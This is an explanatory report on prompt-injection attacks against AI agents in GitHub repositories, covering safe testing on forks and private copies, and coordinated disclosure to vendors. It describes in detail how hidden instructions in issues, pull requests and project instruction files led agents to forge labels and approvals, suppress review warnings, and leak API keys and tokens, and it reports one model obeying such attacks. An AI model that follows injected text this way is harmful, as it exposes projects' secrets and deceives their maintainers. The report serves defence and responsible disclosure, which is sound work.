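# Testing and Reporting Prompt-Injection Flaws in AI Agents: Forks, Test Labs and Disclosure to Vendors

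## How agents in code repositories are hijacked, and how flaws are ordinarily reported

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or posting comments. Many software projects now run agents inside their repositories, which store a project's code and its history online. On GitHub, the largest host of repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request), propose a change to the code through a pull request, or comment on either. Busy projects receive more of these than their maintainers can read, so they let agents do some of the sorting and reviewing.

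This exposes the agents to prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. If the model complies, a stranger can use whatever capabilities the agent has. Researchers and attackers have both worked on this since 2025. Reporting such a flaw is harder than reporting an ordinary bug, partly because it is often unclear whose flaw it is.

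Many repositories are exposed to these attacks, but few attacks are known so far. For *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found about 30,300 automation files that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for instructions hidden from human readers. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. The true number is higher, since they left out visible instructions. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were aimed at repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, so the attackers were choosing their targets.

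### One issue, from the stranger to the label

In a hypothetical example, the maintainers of a free program for cataloguing garden seeds use a triage agent, which reads each new issue and labels it "bug", "question" or "urgent". A visitor opens an issue saying that the print button cuts off the last line of the page. Below this, the visitor adds a sentence addressed to the agent, claiming that the maintainers have already looked at the report and want it marked "urgent".

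When someone opens the issue, GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, follows the project's workflow, a file of instructions for that event. GitHub starts a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, to execute the workflow. According to Microsoft, the runner may receive the code, a token for acting on the repository, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and keys for outside services, depending on how the project configured it. Such credentials are called the workflow's secrets.

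The workflow then calls an action, a ready-made step that someone else has written. In an agentic workflow, the action starts an AI agent and often comes from the company that makes the agent. Some actions first check who caused the event. By default, Anthropic's action starts the agent only if that person has permission to change the repository. But a triage agent is of little use if it ignores outsiders, so projects that want triage tend to let anyone start the agent.

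Next, the action builds the prompt by adding the issue's title and body to the maintainers' instruction ("choose a label for this issue"). It sends the result to the model as one text, in which the visitor's sentence about urgency appears a few lines below that instruction.

If the model follows the instruction, the label can reach the issue by either of two routes described in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The agent may have a labelling tool and call it directly. Or the model may only return the word "urgent", which an ordinary script later in the workflow applies as a label, so the model needs no tools. Wang and colleagues traced both routes in a labelling workflow that OpenAI ran in the public repository of Codex, its coding agent. The workflow pasted the title and body of each issue into the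 prompt, was open to all users, and passed the model's answer to a second job that set the labels.

In the seed project, the damage is one wrong label, which a maintainer removes. Real attackers have tried the same thing with higher stakes. Eight of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found tried to forge an agent's verdict. One told a triage classifier at Microsoft that someone had already reviewed the issue and that it must pass. The attackers put their text in HTML comments, which GitHub omits from the displayed page but an agent receives in the raw text, so the agent reads text that the maintainer doesn't see on the page.

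Nakibly and Babo also replayed all 43 attacks offline against five recent models, using mock tools that recorded requested actions without executing them. Four of the models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, followed the instructions in eight attacks, including four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. These figures are rough because each model gave a single response and the prompts only approximated those of the real projects. Still, a project would naturally choose a small, fast model like Luna for a job that runs on every new issue.

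### When the agent can run commands

If the seed project's agent also has a shell, meaning it can run commands on the runner, an attacker can hijack it in the same way but do much more harm. Maintainers might give it a shell so that it can reproduce bugs before labelling them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that, by default, everything in a workflow job runs in one trust domain, and secrets sit in environment variables and files that every process on the machine can see. A hijacked agent can look for secrets there, then send them to an outside server or write them in a public comment on the issue, where the attacker can read them.

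The harm depends on which secret the attacker steals. A key for a model provider lets the attacker run up the project's bill, a token with write permission lets them change the code, and a publishing token lets them put out a false release that reaches everyone who installs the program. Stealing secrets was the most common goal in Nakibly and Babo's census, accounting for 19 of the 43 attacks.

Microsoft recommends a rule of thumb called the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the power to change things or communicate outside. The plain labelling agent may break this rule, and so be worth attacking, even though it seems to handle nothing confidential. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security firm GMO Flatt Security, points out that Anthropic's action needs an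 Anthropic API key to run, and that key is a secret. RyotaK adds that permission to label issues on GitHub is also permission to edit other people's issues.

Taking secrets away from an agent removes the worst outcomes, but GitHub notes that a hijacked agent can still flood a project with pointless issues or put objectionable links in them. GitHub built its own product for agentic workflows on the assumption that the agent will sometimes obey the wrong person. The product runs the agent in a separate container, keeps the model key in a proxy outside that container, and holds back everything the agent tries to write until fixed checks have been run on it.

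### Why prompt injection resists patching

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers fixed that flaw with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never executes the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted part or train the model to give it less weight, but the model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. He doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate prompt injection and proposes treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged system that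 outsiders may always be able to mislead.

He adds that blocking known attack phrases helps little, because an attacker can reword a request without limit. A warning in the prompt has a related weakness, since it is just more text in the same prompt as the attack. For this reason, Wang and colleagues did not count lines such as "ignore prompt injection attempts" as a safeguard when they searched for vulnerable workflows.

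Training has made models measurably harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5 percent, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a maintainer might well notice 200 strange issues. But the calculation shows why a low success rate is weaker protection than eliminating the flaw when attackers can open issues so easily.

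Language models are not deterministic, so the same prompt injection can work in one run and fail in the next, but tests on real workflows suggest that a given attack often strongly favors one result. Isbarov and colleagues ran each of their attacks five times on GitHub Actions, and all five runs of each attack had the same result. They saw runs disagree only on Hugging Face, where one attack succeeded once in five tries. Averages, such as the 19.6 percent of attack runs that an automated judge scored as compromised in *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, can make individual attacks look more random than these results suggest. Five runs is still a small sample, and Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that fails all five times could have a true success rate as high as 43 percent.

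Changing the model made a bigger difference. Two attacks that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on Claude Opus 4.7. If a vendor's staff test a researcher's proof of concept on a different model and it fails, they have learned little about the configuration the researcher attacked.

A patch also often narrows a flaw without closing it. After RyotaK reported that secrets could leak through a summary page that Anthropic's action published by default, Anthropic switched the page off. A permitted command for reading issues could still leak the same data, so Anthropic wrapped that command in a filter. RyotaK records "several rounds of remediation and follow-up bypasses" between February and April 2026. Each repair blocked one way of leaking data, but injected instructions could still manipulate the model.

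Limits set in ordinary software, outside the model, can permanently prevent particular harms. If a token has no permission to change code, the agent cannot change code with it, whatever instructions the model has come to follow. Most of the advice in this field amounts to moving protection from the model to limits of this kind.

### Four places for a flaw, and who can repair each

Every successful injection involves a model that followed the wrong text, and only the model's developer can train it to resist better. A project benefits from that training once it, or the action it uses, switches to the newer model. By the argument above, the training makes a successful injection less likely but does not rule it out.

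The software around the model can also contain ordinary bugs. This software, the vendor's agent or action, decides who may start a run, which tools the model gets and what those tools can see. RyotaK found that the permission check in Anthropic's action let through any GitHub app, a type of automated account, on the assumption that an administrator must have installed it, but outsiders can register their own apps. Anthropic corrected the check four days after the report. Microsoft found that the file-reading tool in the same product ran outside the isolation Anthropic had built around commands. Flaws like these can be tied to a version number and fixed in the conventional way. Projects that follow the vendor's latest release get the fix automatically, while projects that have pinned an older version keep the flaw until someone updates the pin.

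Isbarov and colleagues give an example that clearly separates the model's role from that of the surrounding software. A coding agent looks for a file of project instructions and follows it as if the owner had written it. If the agent loads that file from a stranger's pull request, the model has no way to detect that a stranger wrote it. Making the model better at refusing would not help much, because the software has already presented the text as the owner's instructions.

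Vendors also publish workflow templates for projects to copy. Anthropic's template for sorting issues let any user trigger the agent, and many repositories inherited the weakness, according to RyotaK. Wang and colleagues found an unsafe path in Google's official template for its Gemini agent, and Google has since corrected it. Correcting a template does not fix existing copies. The vendor can warn people, but each project has to edit its own file.

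The remaining factor is the configuration chosen by the deploying project, which sets up the agent in its own repository. Its maintainers may have given all users access to the agent, supplied a token with more permissions than the task needs, or allowed the agent to use a shell for a job that only requires reading. Only they can change these settings, usually by editing a few lines. Two of the projects that Wang and colleagues notified, the medical-imaging tool nnU-Net and the model-training toolkit XTuner, fixed their workflows and received their own CVEs, the public identifiers that scanners and administrators use to track vulnerabilities.

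In practice the categories overlap, and the blame is shared. Anthropic's documentation called the setting that admits all users "RISKY" and advised keeping it to workflows with very limited permissions. A vendor in that position can fairly say that it warned projects, but a project can just as fairly answer that it copied the vendor's own example, which had the setting switched on. Wang and colleagues want makers of actions to build in access checks and to keep trusted instructions apart from outside content. They also want workflow authors to restrict who can trigger the agent and to check its output against a fixed list before anything acts on it. They lean towards giving the makers more of the responsibility, because they consider it fragile to rely on every workflow author to add a guard. That seems right, since only 21 of the 1,033 AI-related actions they examined offered an explicit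 control over who may start the run.

### The ordinary course of a report

The established way to report software flaws is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and agrees with the responsible party on when to publish, so that a fix can come first. On GitHub, a project can turn on private vulnerability reporting, which lets anyone file a private report, according to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*. If the feature is off, the finder follows the project's security policy or, if there is none, opens a public issue that asks for a security contact without giving details of the flaw.

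The recipient then triages the report by confirming receipt, trying to reproduce the problem and judging how serious it is. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* advises maintainers to acknowledge a report quickly, even when nobody is free to investigate, and to involve the reporter in checking it. Triage of a prompt-injection report also involves deciding whose flaw it is, and the report can stall if the vendor attributes the problem to the project's configuration.

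The maintainers then prepare a fix, ideally in private. GitHub lets them open a draft security advisory, a notice that only they and the reporter can see while they work on the repair. From the draft they can request a CVE. Once the fix is available, they publish the advisory to tell users which versions are affected and what to do. GitHub's Dependabot service then automatically alerts projects that depend on a vulnerable version. The finder usually publishes a technical account at the same time, or somewhat later to give users time to update.

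An advisory of this kind works well for a flaw in a vendor's action, because the action has releases that a scanner can compare. It works badly for a copied template, because nobody has a list of the copies and they have no version number. Even when an advisory would work, some maintainers make a silent fix, which closes or narrows a flaw without an advisory or a CVE. GitHub warns that unmarked fixes cause problems for downstream users, who have no reason to think the update is urgent.

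The alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes the flaw without waiting for a fix. *5 reasons to strive for better disclosure processes* (2024), from the American security firm Trail of Bits, gives the standard objection, that publication can alert attackers before a fix is ready. The argument in favour is that users learn of a danger the vendor may be ignoring, and the vendor comes under pressure to act. Under GitHub's guidance, publication is acceptable when the finder has tried to reach the maintainers and had no answer, or when the maintainers have asked for too long a delay. Organisations differ on how long is too long.

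Many large companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports within its written scope. GitHub's *Coordinated Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities* describes the company's bounty as a reward for the effort of finding and reporting flaws. GitHub pairs it with a safe harbour policy, under which it promises not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows the rules. Anthropic paid RyotaK $3,800 for the findings in its action and another $1,000 for the later bypasses. A company can pay for a report without issuing an advisory, because it makes the two decisions separately.

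## Tests on forks: an unknown actor's public fork and Aikido's private copy

In June 2026, Microsoft described someone testing a prompt injection on a fork of a major open-source documentation project, which it did not name. A fork is a copy of a repository that GitHub keeps linked to the original. A workflow in this fork let an AI agent try to resolve each new issue. The agent worked unsupervised and could search the repository, read its files and open a pull request with its changes.

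The actor opened an issue that looked like a request for a diagnostic feature but told the agent to find a particular page, add specific content to it, and immediately open a pull request. The agent found the page and added an invisible image tag carrying a script. If a maintainer had merged the change, the script would have run in the browser of everyone who read that page and sent their session tokens, which keep people logged in to a site, to a server the actor had chosen.

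Microsoft believes the actor was using the fork to learn which payloads work "before disclosing or exploiting them", but did not claim to know which of the two the actor planned to do. Microsoft also did not identify the fork's owner, who may have been a third person using it for real work. In that case, this was an attack on that person rather than a test.

### What an observer can see

To tell a researcher from an attacker, it would help to know whether the copy is public, whose credentials the agent holds, where the captured data goes, and whether the tester reports the flaw, but an outsider can see only some of this.

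A reader can infer little about an owner's intentions from the fact that a fork is public, because GitHub's fork button makes only public copies of public repositories. Searches like Microsoft's also miss researchers who test on private copies, so the tests that outsiders see come disproportionately from attackers and careless researchers.

The credentials matter more. An agent running on a copy can leak only what the copy's owner gave it, but a tester who extracts keys from a live project is taking someone else's, whatever the tester intends. An observer can't read a repository's secrets, but can usually tell whether it is a copy or a live project.

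An observer can often see from the payload where the data is sent, but usually can't tell who runs the server. In Microsoft's case, the script was built to collect real session tokens. This is some evidence of bad intent, since a harmless message would also have proved that the script ran. But it isn't strong evidence, because vendors judge reports partly by the damage they demonstrate, which gives researchers a reason to build realistic payloads too.

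A report to the vendor would be the best evidence of good faith, but it is the hardest for outsiders to see. Reports are private at first, and some vendors fix flaws silently, so the lack of an advisory months later doesn't prove that nobody reported the flaw.

People can also declare their purpose. GitHub asks those who post potentially harmful research to label it in the project's README file or in code comments, and to list a contact in a file called SECURITY.md, which gives worried observers somebody to ask. But an attacker can also write a disclaimer. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) documented an account that called itself an "autonomous security research agent" while it stole a token from one of GitHub's most popular repositories.

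### What a fork reproduces

A fork starts with the original repository's history and files, including workflow files. According to GitHub's *Forks*, it has its own issues, pull requests, automation settings and members.

A new fork does not start with a working agent. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that workflows stay off in a fork until someone enables them there. The original repository's secrets are not copied either, so if the agent needs a model key, the fork's owner has to supply one. The agent on the documentation fork was running, so somebody had set it up, which gives Microsoft's reading some support.

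Once the owner has enabled workflows, an issue opened in the fork starts the fork's own triage workflow, much as it would in the original. But when someone opens a pull request from a fork to the original, GitHub sends the event to the original, and nothing runs on the fork. To test a pull-request attack, a tester has to open the pull request from one branch (a parallel line of work) to another inside the fork, and choosing the original as the destination by mistake would attack the live project.

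GitHub restricts what a pull request from a fork can do to the original repository. Under the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, the workflow gets a read-only token and no other secrets, and a maintainer may have to approve a newcomer's first run. Under another trigger, `pull_request_target`, the workflow runs in the context of the original repository's default branch so that it can label or comment on outsiders' pull requests, and it can have access to secrets and write permission. GitHub warns against using this trigger to run code from the pull request, and attackers have repeatedly exploited projects that did so.

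A fork can also make an attack look easier than it is. Public forks do not inherit the original's permissions, and testers have full rights on their own forks. A tester who opens an issue on their own fork therefore passes the default permission check in Anthropic's action, which they would fail on the original. To test the attack fairly, they need to open the issue from a second account with no rights on the fork.

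GitHub's own product for agentic workflows skips every job when the repository is a fork. GitHub's *Fork Support* explains that forks lack the necessary secrets and context, and that there is no safe way to run agents with partial configuration. A failed injection on such a fork therefore doesn't show whether the original is vulnerable, because no model read the payload. Testing one of these workflows requires a separate repository with a complete configuration.

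A researcher who tests on a public fork in effect publishes the payload, possibly before telling the vendor about the flaw. GitHub groups an original repository, its forks and the forks of those forks into a repository network, and every repository in a network has the same visibility. The owner of a public fork therefore can't make only the fork private. If the original goes private, existing public forks stay public in a separate network.

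### Why deleting the fork does not remove the evidence

Git, the version-control system GitHub is built on, stores each saved set of changes as a commit and identifies it by a hash, a long string calculated from the commit's contents. Bachmeyer (2025) points out in a message to a security mailing list, *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, that GitHub uses a common storage pool for a repository and its forks.

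The web address of a commit combines a repository's name with the commit's hash, and GitHub can find that hash anywhere in the shared pool. Somebody can therefore make a commit in their own fork, put its hash after the original repository's name, and get a page that appears to belong to the original, all without permission from its maintainers. GitHub warns that the commit belongs to no branch of that repository and may come from a fork, but the address looks genuine.

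Anyone who knows a commit's hash can still open the commit through the fork network after the owner deletes the fork, as the security company Truffle Security has explained. This applies to a payload saved in a file and to any change that a hijacked agent committed. The text of an issue is not stored in a commit, so it does not stay available this way, but anyone could have read or copied it while the fork was public.

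Investigators have used this. In February 2026 an attacker targeted Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and the original repository later went private. GitHub then made another account's public fork the new root of the fork network. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes how the company retrieved the attacker's commit through that fork, although the account that made the commit no longer existed.

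### Aikido's private copy of Gemini CLI

The security company Aikido avoided these problems by testing on a private copy with no link to the original. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes the test, which Aikido made public in December 2025. The test targeted the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A workflow in that repository used Google's own action to triage issues and put each issue's title and body in the prompt.

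As a precaution, Google's workflow passed the issue's text through environment variables, which stops the runner's shell from executing that text as a command. But the model still received the text. The agent also had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. It could run only a few commands, but one of them edited issues.

Aikido's test issue began with a complaint about a login button, followed by text posing as additional project instructions. The agent obeyed that text and used the editing command to write its credentials into the body of the issue. In Google's public repository, every visitor could have read them, so the short list of permitted commands would not have kept them secret.

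Aikido tested on a private, unlinked copy of the repository. Daelman calls it a "private, unlinked fork", but on GitHub a fork is always linked to its original, and a fork of a public repository is public. The copy used debug or test credentials, and no valid Google token was at risk.

A tester can copy a public workflow exactly and still have to guess what the real credentials allow. Lisichkin (2026), of the security company Pillar, ran into this problem in *I'll Just Call You* after finding flaws in another Google repository, the one for its Agent Development Kit. He worked in a lab project with his own accounts. He could show that an attacker might steal a long-lived token and a Google Cloud key from the runner, but public information did not reveal what permissions either had. He reported the flaws without assuming the worst. That seems right, because the vendor can look up a token's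 permissions, whereas an outsider could find out only by stealing the token and trying it.

Aikido reported the Gemini CLI flaw through Google's reward programme for open-source software, and Google fixed it within four days. The report seems to have produced no CVE, since Underhill (2025), in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, notes that the vulnerability is not tied to one.

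### Publishing the rules and withholding the names

Aikido counted at least five Fortune 500 companies whose workflows had the same pattern as Google's. It withheld details about companies that had not yet fixed the problem and said it would add more once they had. At the same time, it published detection rules for Opengrep, an open-source tool that searches code for risky patterns, so anyone could check their own workflow files.

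Anyone can read the workflow files in public repositories, so an attacker could also run the same rules over thousands of them. Withholding a company's name gives limited protection if a free tool can find its workflow. Aikido also published the text of the issue that had worked on its copy of Gemini CLI. That text no longer endangered Google's repository, but other projects with a similar setup may not have changed anything.

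However, the rules help defenders more than attackers. Once Aikido had described the flaw, a competent attacker could have written a search for it. Sharma reports that hackerbot-claw had its own index of vulnerable patterns, with nine classes and 47 sub-patterns. Most maintainers are not security specialists and would not write a rule themselves. Aikido also could not have contacted every project privately, because it had no way of knowing about them all, and only people with access to a private repository can check it.

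Detection rules help only the projects that run them. BoostSecurity's scanner, poutine, flagged the flaw in Trivy's workflow on 29 November 2025, but the workflow was still vulnerable when it was attacked three months later. According to BoostSecurity, the free version of the scanner would easily have caught the flaw too. The flaw involved ordinary code rather than prompt injection, but the same limit applies to rules that detect prompt injection.

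On balance, Aikido's decision to publish the rules looks right, mainly because the maintainers of many unknown projects would otherwise have had no easy way to check their workflows. The case for printing a working payload is much weaker, because a maintainer can learn from a rule that a workflow is unsafe without having the text that exploits it. Aikido also had a commercial interest in attention, since it sells a scanner that looks for the same pattern. This doesn't make the rules less useful, but it is a reason to judge each part of the publication separately.

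### Attackers who prepared on forks

In March 2025 attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that more than 23,000 repositories used. Their rehearsal on forks is the best-documented one, though it involved no AI agent. Gil, Hahami and colleagues reconstructed the attack for the American security company Palo Alto Networks in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*.

The attackers first stole a token from a maintainer of reviewdog/action-setup, a smaller action that tj-actions relied on indirectly. On 11 March a throwaway account forked the smaller action and pushed 13 commits, some with variations of a credential-collecting payload and others cleaning up. It pushed another 15 to a fork of a related action. About an hour and a half after making the first fork, the attackers used the stolen token to move the "v1" tag in the real repository to a malicious commit from the fork.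 A tag is a label that points to a commit, so workflows that used "v1" would now run the malicious one. Because the fork and the original shared storage, the attackers didn't have to add the commit to any branch of the original. They switched the tag back to a clean commit less than two hours later.

The next day a second throwaway account forked tj-actions/changed-files and three repositories of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. In the changed-files fork, it practised creating and deleting two version tags. In its fork of Coinbase's agentkit, it opened pull requests within the fork and experimented with a workflow that used one of those tags. On 14 March the real agentkit workflow ran a malicious version of the action and leaked a token with write access to the repository. Coinbase removed the workflow within 90 minutes and told the researchers that the attack had done no damage. Twenty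 minutes after the removal, the attackers redirected every tag of tj-actions/changed-files to malicious code, which exposed the secrets of projects that used the action.

These accounts had vanished from GitHub by the time Gil and colleagues looked for them, but the researchers recovered the commits through the addresses of the original repositories. The attackers had used the forks both to practise and to hold the code for the real attack, unlike in Microsoft's case. A prompt injection in an issue is only text, so an attacker can work out the wording on a fork and later paste it into the original repository, leaving no technical link between the two.

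The hackerbot-claw campaign of February 2026 gives weaker evidence of rehearsal. BoostSecurity detected payloads in the attacker's forks while the attacker was still preparing them, so watching public forks can give some warning, though it may be short. An account called MegaGame10418 forked Trivy and pushed its payload to a pull request 28 minutes later, about five hours before the main campaign began. One of Trivy's maintainers believes this account and hackerbot-claw were probably the same attacker, based on the project's audit logs.

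A month earlier, MegaGame10418 had tried the same technique on a test repository belonging to New Relic, a software company. BoostSecurity suspects that the account was refining its payloads there. But it says the repository may have been a training exercise, because the flaws were basic and at least two other accounts, one of which looked like a legitimate tester's, attacked it on the same day.

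Hackerbot-claw did most of its testing on live targets. Sharma found that it made six attempts on awesome-go, a popular list of software, over 18 hours. The first four failed for technical reasons, and the last two ran its code. Unlike a researcher, an anonymous attacker risks little beyond detection when an attempt on a live project fails, so the attacker can often do without a fork.

The same campaign included one attempt at prompt injection. The account replaced CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Anthropic's agent loads, and submitted the change in a pull request to ambient-code/platform. In the new file, the account told the agent to commit a note announcing a successful proof of concept and to post a fake approval of the pull request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack, refused, and warned the maintainers. It also refused a subtler second version. The workflow did not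 permit the agent to write files or run Git operations, so the unauthorised commit should have failed even if the model had complied.

If it had succeeded, the note would have made the attack look like research. The attacker did something similar at Trivy, where it used a stolen token to post a jokey message telling the maintainers that it had revoked the token and they were safe. According to Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, the token was also used to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious extension for a code editor.

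Hackerbot-claw used a fork to deliver a prompt injection, and the tj-actions attackers rehearsed with ordinary code. The evidence that anyone rehearses prompt injections on forks is still Microsoft's one sighting, along with its opinion of what that sighting meant.

### Making a safe copy

The first step is to copy the project's files into a new private repository instead of using GitHub's fork button. Aikido did this, and Adnan Khan did it with a mirror of the coding agent Cline. This keeps the payload out of public view and out of the original's repository network. It also prevents the tester from sending a pull request to the live project by mistake, because GitHub doesn't link the two repositories.

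The copy should hold only credentials that the tester has created for it, with as few permissions as the test allows. If the attack works, they will leak, but the tester can revoke them afterwards without losing anything. A personal key that the tester uses elsewhere is a bad choice even in a private repository, since the model's provider and any outside service in the test may also receive it.

The same caution applies to where the data ends up. In the Trivy attack, MegaGame10418 sent stolen data to a public service that records incoming web requests. BoostSecurity found the address in the payload and could look up when that address had last received a request. A researcher who uses such a service should assume that others can look too. Aikido's test wrote a dummy value into an issue inside the private copy, which proves the same point without an outside server.

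To make the test realistic, the tester should trigger the agent from a second account with the rights a stranger would have. Lisichkin used separate accounts to play the different people in his lab, because his attack relied on one agent posting as a trusted collaborator to start another agent reserved for maintainers. The copy should also use the same model and version of the action as the original. If the tester has to guess at a setting or a token's permissions, the tester should identify the guess in the report so that the vendor can check it first.

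Some researchers plant a harmless marker on the live project instead of testing a copy. Before Lisichkin's report, one did this on Google's Agent Development Kit repository by getting the triage agent to post a meaningless phrase in a public comment. This method is quick and can prove that the real agent is vulnerable. But it uses someone else's system and credentials, and permission from the hosting platform does not cover it. GitHub states that it cannot authorise research on behalf of third parties or protect researchers from legal action by them.

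A public marker also shows everyone that the agent takes instructions from strangers. When Lisichkin saw the comment, he concluded that he no longer needed to show that injection was possible and went straight to looking for a more damaging use of it. He reported his findings to Google, but an attacker could have read the same comment.

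## Tests in a laboratory: Microsoft's workflow and the GitInject repositories

Microsoft mentioned the documentation fork in passing while describing its own test. Its Threat Intelligence team wanted to know whether a stranger could steal a project's secrets through Claude Code Action, the GitHub action that runs Anthropic's coding agent. The team built a workflow for the test so it didn't have to touch anyone else's project.

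### Microsoft's workflow

Anthropic's action can run the agent's shell commands in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine, and remove secrets from the environment variables those commands can see. The removal turns on automatically when a project lets people without write access start the agent. Microsoft opened its workflow to such users so that this protection would be active. A tester who left the workflow closed to them might attack a less protected version of the product and report a leak that Anthropic had already stopped.

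The team also gave the agent a shell and a system prompt that told it to open a remote session on the runner. No real project would write such a prompt, but the team needed it only to get onto the machine and inspect it. The team then had a frontier AI model search for weaknesses by black-box testing, which means probing a system without seeing its source code. After an hour the model had found nothing useful.

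The team then switched to the source code, giving the model the code of the action and of the underlying software library, which Anthropic distributes in a deliberately hard-to-read form. Staff directed the model, checked its findings and tried variations. With its help, they found that the isolation covered shell commands but not the agent's file-reading tool. That tool ran inside the agent's own process, where the Anthropic API key was still present.

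If the team had stopped after the first hour, it might have concluded that the product was sound. The search was short, but the bigger limitation was probably that the model was looking for a gap between two tools without seeing how either was built. Attackers can read the action's code because it is public.

To confirm the flaw, the team wrote a prompt injection of the kind a stranger could put in an issue. The agent used the file-reading tool and printed the key. The attack also bypassed Claude's tendency to withhold credentials and GitHub's secret scanner, which hides text in known credential formats. Whether a real attacker could collect the key would depend on the project's settings, such as whether its agent may fetch web pages or post comments. The test shows that the leak was possible, but Microsoft didn't publish how often the attack succeeded.

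Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026 through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Anthropic mitigated it on 5 May, in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, by making the file-reading tool refuse to open certain system files. Microsoft published its account on 5 June. The fix is narrower than running the tool in the same sandbox as shell commands, which Microsoft points out would have kept the key hidden.

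### GitInject's temporary repositories

Microsoft studied one product closely. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, an open-source program, to run the same kinds of attack against several products under real conditions.

For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository and fills it with a workflow, some source files and any secrets the workflow needs. It puts the attack text into a pull request, an issue or a file, then triggers the event through GitHub's API. GitHub runs the agent on an ordinary runner. GitInject waits for the workflow to finish, collects the logs, checks what happened and deletes the repository. The payload is publicly visible until then, but for much less time than on a fork that its owner leaves up.

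When possible, GitInject determines whether an attack worked by checking the repository for direct evidence, such as a token in a comment. It avoids asking a language model because the injected text could fool that model too. But direct checks don't work for attacks on an agent's judgement, which succeed when a code review leaves out a warning it should have contained. Isbarov and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge these attacks and manually checked every verdict they reported.

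GitInject tested eleven attacks on workflows built around Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cline, an open-source coding agent. Some attacks tried to steal credentials or list the owner's private repositories. Others tried to make the agent approve flawed code or run up the owner's bill. Not every attack applies to every workflow, so there were 23 pairings. Each was run five times with each model tried on it, and in 15 pairings the attack succeeded with at least one model.

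The most successful route was the file of project instructions that a coding agent loads before it starts work. In one experiment, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared tokens, and Claude flagged the flaw. The experimenters then added an instruction file to the same pull request, telling the reviewer that another team handled code of that kind. With that file in place, Claude's review mentioned only unrelated problems. The flawed code was the same both times, so the comparison isolates the effect of the file.

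A second comparison changed only the position of the payload. An instruction to recover Google's model key failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when it arrived in the description of a pull request. It succeeded in all five when it was placed in the instruction file. In ten of 14 such comparisons across seven models, the payload worked in the file but failed in the description.

*GitInject*'s main claim, that every provider was vulnerable in its default configuration, needs two qualifications. First, Google's example workflow uses the safer of GitHub's two pull-request triggers, but the experimenters replaced it with the riskier one, an option that Google documents with a warning. Second, the results depended heavily on the model. Both attacks that used an instruction file worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro but failed on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The only attack that worked on all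 the providers was an enormous pull request that ran up the bill by making the agent read it and answer at length. It cost the project's owner about $1.11 each time.

Isbarov and colleagues also tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
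|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Stop saving the GitHub token on the runner | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 2 |
| All three, and ignore pull requests from outsiders | 3 | 0 |

The first defence takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason not to use it. The rule in the last row was bound to score zero, because it ignores outsiders and all nine attacks came from outsiders. It also leaves outside contributors without automated review.

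### Why simulators missed working attacks

Live tests are slow because setting up a repository for each attempt typically takes one or two minutes. Each attempt also uses paid computing time. Earlier researchers mostly tested agents in simulators, where stand-ins for the agent's tools return invented or prepared answers. Isbarov and colleagues checked how well three published simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, would have predicted their live results.

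They wrote ten injection tasks and combined them with five models and two jobs, reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed build. Of the 100 combinations, 69 could run in all three simulators (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) and had a matching live result. The attack succeeded on GitHub in 14 of these 69. AgentDojo missed ten of those 14, and the other two simulators missed all of them.

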